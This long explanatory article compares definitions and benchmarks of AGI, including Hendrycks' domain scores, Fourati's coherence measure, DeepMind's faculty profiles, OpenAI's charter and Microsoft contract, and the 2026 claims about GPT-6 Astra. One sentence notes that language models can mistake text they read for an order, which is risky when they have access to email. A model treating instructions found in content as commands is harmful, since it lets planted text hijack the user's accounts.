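Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The weighting has a large effect on the score. GPT-5 did best in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, three of the ten domains, which consist largely of what people learn at school. It would score about 47% if these three counted as one domain, or about 61% if the two long-term memory domains were combined instead. Within the domains, transcribing speech is worth four points and planning only one, though few people hiring an assistant would weight them that way.

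A more basic objection is that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. A child who can't say which letter is missing from "do_r" probably can't read well. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but no points for tasks with letters, because it takes in text as fragments, often whole words, and has trouble identifying the letters inside them. Morris and colleagues say that researchers should check whether a psychological test suits computers before using it on them.

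Tests for humans also rely on the fact that people's abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve a calculus problem will almost certainly remember doing so the next day, so nobody needs to test for that. GPT-5 might solve the problem but not remember it the next day. To avoid missing such gaps, Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities separately instead of inferring one from another.

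However, the list of abilities also comes from factor analysis, which detects ways in which people differ and so can miss an ability that nearly all adults share. For example, adults hardly ever mistake a sentence in a document they are reading for an order from their employer, so intelligence tests have no reason to check for this. Language models sometimes do make this mistake, and it can matter a great deal if the model has access to someone's email.

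### Capability contortions

A jagged profile can be hard to notice in everyday use, because people use a system's strengths in some areas to make up for its weaknesses in others. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions." For example, a model that can't store memories may still have a large context window, which lets it take a lot of text into account at once. If a programmer supplies the whole program and the notes from yesterday's session, the model will seem to remember the project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this workaround is inefficient, uses a lot of computation, and fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

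Their other example is search. A model that often makes things up can look up facts before it answers, which hides how unreliable its own recall is. Search also hides the lack of a memory that grows with experience. A lawyer's assistant may find the right statute every time but still not know, after fifty letters, how the lawyer likes a letter to begin.

Whether a workaround should count depends on whether the test is meant to measure the model or the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues look for the underlying ability. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, and would ask how well it keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. By their standard, a system that makes reliable notes and consults them has a memory. People use diaries in a similar way, and the standard fits Morris and colleagues' principle that only abilities count.

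Longer tests would settle much of this disagreement. Notes that work well for an afternoon may be useless after a month, when there are too many to read and some contradict each other. A month-long test would show whether the notes still work, and no one would have to decide if they are real memory.

Testing the whole system also has a drawback. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues don't have a general solution, but say that the human participants should at least have the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but it then measures how well each does with a search engine.

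### Averages and the zero

An ordinary average lets strengths offset weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired because it had scored zero for storing memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and proposes a stricter way of combining the scores. It uses the generalised mean:

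M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

- s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten domains.
- p is an exponent that controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The lower it is, the more the weak scores matter.

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. GPT-5's scores of 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 add up to 57, so the mean is 5.7 out of 10, or 57%.

With p = 0.5, the calculation takes the square root of each score, averages the roots and squares the result. The roots add up to about 22.15, so their average is 2.215, and squaring that gives about 4.9 out of 10, or 49%.

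The formula is undefined at p = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its geometric mean is zero, even though the other nine scores have a geometric mean of about 5.8 out of 10. A single zero also reduces the result to zero when p is negative.

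Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 rather than picking one exponent. A system with the same score in every domain would get that score whatever the exponent, while an uneven system scores lower as p falls. Fourati replaces each zero with 0.000001 so that the formula still works.

| Exponent | GPT-5, final scores with a true zero | GPT-5, Fourati's figures (earlier scores, with the floor) |
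|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 57% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all exponents from −1 to 1 | About 22% | 24% |

GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure, against an ordinary average of 27%. Fourati describes GPT-5's geometric mean as near zero, but the table in the same paper gives 16%. Without the floor, it would be zero. With the final scores, a floor of 1% of full marks would give a geometric mean of about 39%. The overall measure depends less on the floor as long as the floor is tiny, since using a true zero instead would lower the result by only about two points.

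The coherence score is much more sensitive than the ordinary average to the difference between zero and a low score. If GPT-5 had earned one point out of ten for storing memories, its ordinary average would have risen from 57% to 58%, while its coherence score would have more than doubled, to about 48%. Hendrycks and colleagues intend people to grade systems themselves and expect their estimates to differ somewhat, so two careful graders who disagreed about a single point could come to very different conclusions about how close GPT-5 was to AGI.

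Fourati cites GPT-5's scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 as support for the 24% figure. The Pro version scored about 18%, and another setting scored 10%. This is weak evidence because scores on different tests don't share a common scale. In Fourati's table, GPT-5.1 scores 94% on a mathematics competition and 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, so one could easily find a benchmark to match almost any figure.

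Fourati also suggests that 24% is too generous, because the ten domain scores are themselves averages. Combining the scores for narrow abilities with a geometric mean would reduce GPT-5's hearing score from about 60% to nearly zero. But GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech and lost points for things like keeping a beat, which some well-educated adults can't do either. A measure that gives such a system almost no credit for hearing is too strict to be useful.

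How far one ability can make up for another depends on the work. A translator who treats each document separately doesn't need to remember last week's work, but a project manager does, so no single exponent suits both jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the scores for all the domains alongside the total, and Fourati agrees that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

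### A profile in place of a score

Burnell and colleagues' framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, has no total score. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight of them are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which includes knowing what one doesn't know
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response

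The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

Speed is not on the list, though Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of their total. Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. This is a sensible change, because a faster chip can make a system more useful without making it any better at reasoning.

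The evaluation has three steps. Testers first give the system a range of tasks for each faculty, using questions that are kept private. An independent organisation checks the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, and present the ten results as a profile.

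The sample consists of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma, and otherwise represents the general population. Morris and colleagues would compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, which is a tougher standard for specialised work. Many adults with a high-school diploma can't write computer programs, so a system that programs badly could still outperform most of them.

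Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult" is a harder standard to interpret. They say a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in all the domains, not just someone with a degree. Their sample questions range from competition mathematics to judging which of two notes is higher, and many graduates would fail some of them. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Testing a sample of well-educated adults would show how many of them meet the standard.

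Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten can, they say, match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half it matches can be different people each time. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten (one half multiplied by itself ten times). People who are good at one faculty tend to be good at others, so the actual share would be larger, but still well below half. A system could therefore be more evenly capable than most people and still be worse than many of them on some faculty.

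The highest profile they describe is a score at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They would want further scrutiny even of a system that reached it, because no sample of people covers the full range of human ability. They also want testers to report how uncertain each result is, because a task may measure the wrong thing and a model can give very different answers when it tries the same task twice.

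With a profile, no one has to choose weights, but companies and governments ask whether a system is AGI, and someone still has to decide which profiles qualify. A profile also doesn't show how a weakness would affect a system's work. Burnell and colleagues expect poor planning to cause trouble in long tasks, for example, but acknowledge that researchers still need to demonstrate such links. They therefore recommend that anyone putting a system to work also test it on the actual job.

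### Scores for newer models

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unlikely that any system would reach 100% within a year. In August 2026, their project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its scores were too old to show whether they were right.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 aren't enough to determine its overall score. Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC-AGI tests as part of on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was three points short of full marks. A model that gained those three points and otherwise matched GPT-5 would score 60%. Astra may well have improved in other domains too, but finding out would require tests of its hearing, vision, speed and long-term memory.

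Fourati also applied the coherence measure to 17 existing benchmarks, using the results that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 67%. That is nearly three times GPT-5's score, but GPT-5 was also tested on storing new long-term memories, which the 17 benchmarks leave out, and its zero in that domain was the main reason for its low score. Fourati warns against treating such a figure as a fraction of the way to AGI when the tests omit essential abilities.

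Burnell and colleagues illustrated their framework with profiles of three hypothetical systems and published no results for real ones. They reported large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said they were working with academic researchers on private tests to fill those gaps. Until such tests exist, a new model's published benchmark scores are not enough to draw up a full profile of it.

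## Definitions by economic work, autonomy and contract

Some AI companies define their goal by the work a system could do rather than by its mental abilities. The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Gubrud's 1997 definition, it depends on where a machine can replace a person. People can apply it without settling what intelligence is, but they have to decide what each part of the phrase requires.

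### The charter's wording

The charter doesn't say how much autonomy counts as "highly autonomous". On Morris and colleagues' scale, it would presumably mean level 5, where AI acts on its own, or at least level 4, where AI leads the work and people guide it. A system that only answers questions would not meet the charter's definition, however good its answers, although Morris and colleagues would be willing to call it AGI.

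Autonomy is hard to achieve because mistakes accumulate over a long job. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A supervisor who checks every step can prevent most of these failures, but then the system isn't working autonomously. The charter also doesn't specify whether autonomy means what a system could do alone or what its developer lets it do. Under the second reading, a company could put off AGI indefinitely by requiring a person to approve each action.

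In July 2024, news came out that OpenAI had its own five-level scale, which ends with AI that can do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) found it unclear which level corresponded to AGI.

Whether a system can do "most" valuable work depends on whether work is measured by wages or by number of workers. In a hypothetical town, 60 care workers earn $20,000 a year each, 25 clerks earn $50,000 and 15 lawyers earn $100,000. A system that outperforms the clerks and lawyers but can't lift a patient would cover about 70% of the town's wages but only 40% of its workers.

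A system that only matched people would not meet the charter's requirement to "outperform humans". But the charter doesn't specify which people, or whether they can use AI themselves. If they can, the standard rises as their tools improve, because an accountant with a good AI model may do better than either alone. The charter also doesn't specify whether a system outperforms a translator if its translations are slightly worse but cost a hundredth as much, a trade many customers would accept.

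"Economically valuable" most naturally means work that someone would pay for, which leaves out most of what people do at home. A parent looking after a toddler apparently doesn't count, although a childminder uses the same skill for a wage. Physical work counts, since people pay plumbers and nurses, but a system could do "most" economically valuable work without doing any physical work if enough of the economy is office work. Some readers remove physical work from the definition altogether. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as performing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as or better than a human, which also lowers the standard from outperforming people to matching them.

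Because the charter uses the plural "systems", its wording would arguably cover a thousand specialised programs that together outperform people at most work, though it would be strange to call such a collection general. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* avoids this problem by defining AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. A system that gives superb advice but cannot act could therefore meet this definition but not the charter's.

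### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, who had described the field's turn towards specialised programs in 1995, proposed an "employment test" in 2005. He wanted it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. To pass the employment test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. In a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes from his paper, Nilsson measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

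Nilsson then relaxed the test. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) notes that he required only that machines have the potential to completely automate economically important human jobs, whether or not they actually take them over. This answers the objection that employers, unions and lawmakers can keep people in jobs that a machine could do. It also means that testers have to try the machine on the work rather than just count how many jobs have disappeared.

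A system that could do 49% of valuable work would have almost the same effect on the economy as one that could do 51%, yet only the second could be AGI under the charter's threshold. Nilsson's fraction avoids this problem by scoring them 49% and 51%.

His test also covers jobs done by hand. The Foresight Institute treats the "Wozniak test", named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as a special case of it. A machine passes if it can go into any randomly chosen home and make coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, recognise an unfamiliar coffee maker and handle somebody else's cups. Most adults can do this easily, and it has little to do with office work.

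### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers not to use the term AGI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, he wrote about "powerful AI" instead, and gave a list of properties. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the list in January 2026 to make clear what level of AI raises "civilizational concerns" for him. In outline, the system:

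- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing
- can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet
- can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and complete them by itself, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would
- has no body, but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer
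- can run as millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person
- can have its copies work separately on different tasks or together on one

He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024), a commentary from a legal technology organisation, describes powerful AI as quite similar to AGI. The two overlap, but Amodei's standard is much higher than most. A system as good as a typical accountant, paralegal and programmer could do a great deal of the economy's paid work without being smarter than a Nobel laureate in anything. But Amodei doesn't require the system to do most kinds of paid work, and he states explicitly that it doesn't need a body, which the charter leaves the reader to infer.

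The last two properties describe an installation more than a model. The same trained model would fit Amodei's description in a large data centre but fall short of it on a single server, where only a few copies could run. This dependence on hardware would be a flaw when judging intelligence, and Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their profile for a similar reason. It makes more sense when judging consequences, because a million copies working at ten times human speed could do as much in a day as ten million people, provided that the work can be divided among them and doesn't have to wait for experiments to finish.

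*Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a short notice of the 2026 essay, points out that Amodei doesn't mention robust generalisation or abstraction. Chollet would regard that as the central omission, since Amodei's list covers what a system can do but includes little about how it copes with something new. That ability could be implied, because winning a Nobel Prize usually takes more than repeating what one already knows.

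Amodei thought in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in the second essay that it might be one to two years away, and that by about 2027 computing clusters would be large enough to run the millions of copies. The forecast about clusters concerns hardware and is easier to check than the one about when powerful AI will arrive.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

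Nobody has tested a system on most of the work in an economy. Two benchmarks from 2025 sample it in different ways.

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in which people work mainly on computers, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and estate agents. The occupations come from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied the files a worker would need. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

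The main score is the share of comparisons in which the graders prefer the model's work or rate the two equally good. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at just under 48%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for its GPT-5.2. OpenAI has an interest in a test that makes its products look useful, but a competitor's model came first at launch, which is some evidence that OpenAI didn't design the test to favour its own models.

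The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, totaling more than 6,000 hours of work in fields such as architecture, game development, animation and data analysis. The AI system gets the client's instructions and files and has to produce the finished product. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupted files, missing parts or a video much shorter than the client had ordered.

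In the same autumn, the best AI systems were nearly as good as experts on GDPval and almost useless on the Remote Labor Index, though both test paid work. Differences between the tests partly explain the gap. A GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours on average, while a Remote Labor Index project took the freelancer nearly 29, and longer projects leave more room for a mistake that spoils the whole result. The freelance projects also involve far more sound, video and three-dimensional design, where models that are strong in text can be weak.

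The scores also depend on what the testers count as success. GDPval counts a tie as a success, whereas the charter requires a system to outperform people. The Remote Labor Index also accepts work that is only as good as the freelancer's, but a nearly finished building plan counts as a failure, even if a human architect could complete it in an hour. That is the right rule for measuring how much work AI can take over entirely, but it is little help in estimating how much time AI could save the architect.

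Both tests give the system complete instructions at the start. Much of an ordinary job is finding out what a client wants, noticing when instructions don't make sense, and dealing with colleagues. So a system could match experts on 71% of GDPval's tasks and still be unable to hold down any of the 44 jobs. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes an AI system running a small shop in San Francisco that fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. This is only one case, but running a business for months is closer to what "highly autonomous" suggests than writing a single report.

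Neither benchmark covers physical or unpaid work. The scores above are for models from 2025, and are better evidence of how the two tests differ than of what the models of late 2026 can do.

### Value, prices and adoption

Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a measure of intelligence, because a narrow product can be extremely valuable. The iPhone earns billions of dollars without being intelligent. This is a strong objection to any definition based on revenue or profit, but a weaker one to the charter's, because an iPhone can't do a job on its own, let alone outperform people at most work. The thousand specialised programs are a better counterexample to the charter, since they could do the work without any general ability to learn.

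A second difficulty is that the set of valuable work changes as machines take over parts of it. Suppose a country's paid work is worth $100 billion a year, and AI learns to do $60 billion of it. Competition then reduces the price of that work by 90%, to $6 billion, while the rest is still worth $40 billion. AI now does only about 13% of the valuable work, so it would no longer meet the charter's definition, as it would have at the old prices, even though it hasn't lost any ability.

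Fixing the list of work at a certain date would prevent this. The Remote Labor Index does something similar by tracking how far AI reduces the cost of a fixed set of projects, much as a price index tracks a fixed basket of goods. But a fixed list gradually stops describing the economy. A list from 1800 would have been mostly farm labour, and tractors and harvesters now do much of that work, though no one considers them intelligent.

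Machines also often replace workers without doing the same job. In a chapter of the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis writes that a new technology often transforms the whole process, so measuring an AI system's human-level abilities may be irrelevant to predicting how far it will replace people. Travel websites, for instance, took a great deal of business from travel agents, although no website could have done an agent's job.

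Adoption can also lag behind ability by years. A hospital that buys an AI system capable of writing discharge letters still has to connect it to patient records, decide who is liable for errors and persuade doctors to use it. Anyone who measured AGI by its effect on national income would therefore notice it late. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index avoid this delay by testing the ability directly, as Nilsson's relaxed version of the employment test does, but their results don't predict when a hospital will change how it works.

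The best argument for economic definitions is that they measure what many people need to know. A labour ministry planning for unemployment can do little with a score for working memory, and a paralegal deciding whether to retrain wants to know whether and when AI will do a paralegal's work. An economic definition at least addresses these concerns, whereas Chollet's measure of learning efficiency could rise for years without affecting wages, or stay flat while wages fell.

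That argument supports measuring economic effects more than it supports a single threshold called AGI. The effects can begin long before a system does "most" work, and they differ from group to group. Huxiu's article cites a finding that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. It also cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. A young programmer and a government looking at total employment could draw opposite conclusions from these results, and knowing whether AGI had been achieved wouldn't help either of them much. Nilsson's fraction, reported for each occupation, would be more useful to both.

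### The Microsoft agreements

For nearly seven years, the charter's definition also had a commercial function. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The companies' contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, a news item from The Verge, the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter uses the same phrase in the plural, so a collection of specialised programs would have had more trouble qualifying under the contract.

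Under the rule Fortune quoted in 2024, OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI. Huxiu's article interprets the exclusion as a safeguard for the charter's promise that AGI would benefit everyone. On this reading, investors could make money from earlier systems, but AGI would be too important for one company to own. The rule also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. Fortune wrote in 2025 that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

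A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly made the test financial. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information, which had seen documents OpenAI gave to investors. According to that report, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The news site The Decoder describes this as an addition to the charter's test, so a system would have to outperform people at most valuable work and also be able to generate those profits. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published the clause, and the figure rests on The Information's account.

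The phrase "ability to generate" affects how soon the definition could be met. OpenAI was losing money in 2024 and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so a requirement for $100 billion in actual profits would have put AGI many years away. A requirement for the ability to earn them could be met much sooner, but only on the basis of a forecast, and the two companies had opposite interests in its result.

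Hendrycks and colleagues' objection applies fully here. A moderately capable model with a successful advertising business might earn $100 billion, while a far more capable one might earn nothing if competitors offered something just as good at cost, or if its developer gave it away. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to what a system can do, though it makes sense as a way to ensure that investors get their return before their rights expire.

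*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 28 October 2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer decide the matter alone. The agreement also made the decision less consequential, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Microsoft could pursue AGI independently as well.

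The panel could have answered the complaint in Huxiu's article that the people setting the standard for AGI are also the ones trying to meet it. However, The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies hadn't said who would be on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. An independent panel offers limited protection if the two parties choose its members and keep its instructions secret. The Decoder also pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August.

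On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The two companies amended the agreement two months later. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, dated 27 April, OpenAI (2026) listed terms that don't mention AGI, and Microsoft published the same list.

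| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |
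| Selling OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |

The payments are 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report on the amendment. The announcement describes them as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause was dead. That inference is reasonable for the payments and the licence, which now have fixed dates, but less certain for the research methods, which the announcement leaves out. In the same month, OpenAI published new principles that put less weight on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

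At a press briefing in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the briefing from the technology site The New Stack. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Six months earlier, such a declaration would have gone to the expert panel, and Microsoft's exclusive rights and share of OpenAI's revenue would have depended on the panel's answer.

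## Whether AGI has arrived and what depends on the definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within four days, OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia, which made the chips used to train the model, had both said that AGI was here. Neither defined the term. The published test results settle the question under only a few of the definitions that researchers have proposed.

### What OpenAI and Nvidia claimed

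Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but he did not formally declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. He suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model."

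Brockman had come closer to a definition earlier in the year. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as saying he was "70 to 80% there". He expected that within a couple of years AI would handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though its abilities would still be jagged. That standard is specific enough to test. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for operating a computer, which is well short of handling almost any task.

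Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed less attached to the term. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. If he is right, people learned nothing about Astra from Brockman's announcement that they couldn't learn from its test results.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put it more bluntly on X on 6 September, writing "AGI has arrived" in a post that also mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI had used. The Next Web (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang gave no evidence that AGI had arrived. Both companies profit from enthusiasm about AI, which doesn't make the claim false but is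 a reason to want evidence.

Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts this as Huang's third such declaration. In March, he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. R&D World explains that an agent could pass this test by making an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars and then faded, and that Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at 0%. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, noted at the time that recent research papers had reached the opposite conclusion. Huang didn't mention the billion-dollar test in September, and TechSpot reports that he had described the AGI milestone as senseless on an earnings call shortly before.

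Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, who helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, answered that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model pretty impressive and was delighted that it built explicit symbolic models of the games it played, an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade. But he thought the key question was how robust that ability is, and suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize, on whose benchmark Astra got its most striking score, also declined to call it AGI.

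Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at some trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but such failures would rule out AGI only under a definition that requires a system to match people at everything. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that Astra has not achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But if there is no usable definition, nobody can show whether Astra is AGI.

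### Astra under each definition

One of the loosest definitions comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google. Musser quotes him in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* as saying that "we got AGI when we started to have language". Predicting the next word well requires knowledge of both grammar and the world, and a model that has acquired both can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Like Morris and colleagues, he treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, so the first large language models could be general even if they were barely articulate.

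Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, set a much harder standard. They drew up ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours, and count success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two. Forrester objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI. That objection is fair for the screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adults could write, but not for the video game, which many teenagers could master in that time.

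| Definition | Condition | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks through language | Met, as by earlier models |
| Morris and colleagues, Emerging AGI | At least equal to an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks | Met, as by ChatGPT in 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | At least the median of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | Not measured |
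| ARC Prize | Learns any skill a person can, as efficiently | Met for one set of games, otherwise not measured |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matches a well-educated adult in ten domains | Not measured, probably not met |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | Not measured, though some results count against it |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and works alone for days or weeks | Not measured |
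| Marcus and Brundage | Succeeds at eight of ten set tasks | Not met, in Marcus's estimate |
| Huang in March 2026 | Creates a company worth $1 billion | Not met so far |

Earlier models also met the definitions that Astra clearly meets, so those definitions give no reason to date the arrival of AGI to September 2026. ARC Prize's definition is the best candidate for one that Astra meets and earlier models did not. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* judged that AI systems did not meet this kind of definition, based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24% of the foundation's private puzzles. Astra's near-perfect score on the newer games removes that objection. But "any skill" also includes calming an angry customer or running a school timetable, and no one has compared how quickly Astra and people learn such things.

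Long-term memory is still the main obstacle to meeting Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. Astra's memory features keep track of a game or a long conversation, but Hendrycks and colleagues would treat them as a workaround.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of work, and the closest published results are mixed. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a report from an organisation of AGI researchers, lists OpenAI's own figures, including Astra's score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of multi-step business workflows across different applications. A system that fails at most of these is hard to describe as highly autonomous. However, no human score is given for comparison, so the figure can't show whether Astra outperforms people. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on a version of GDPval, the testing firm Artificial Analysis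 ranked Astra well below the position its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had held.

The size of the improvement also depends on which tests are used. Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one index, and Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on it, the same as Sol. The firm revised the index on 7 September, and Astra shared first place on the new version with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

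Mathematics is the field where Astra comes closest to Amodei's standard. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. But Amodei's definition covers most relevant fields. The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with work that other models did. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it.

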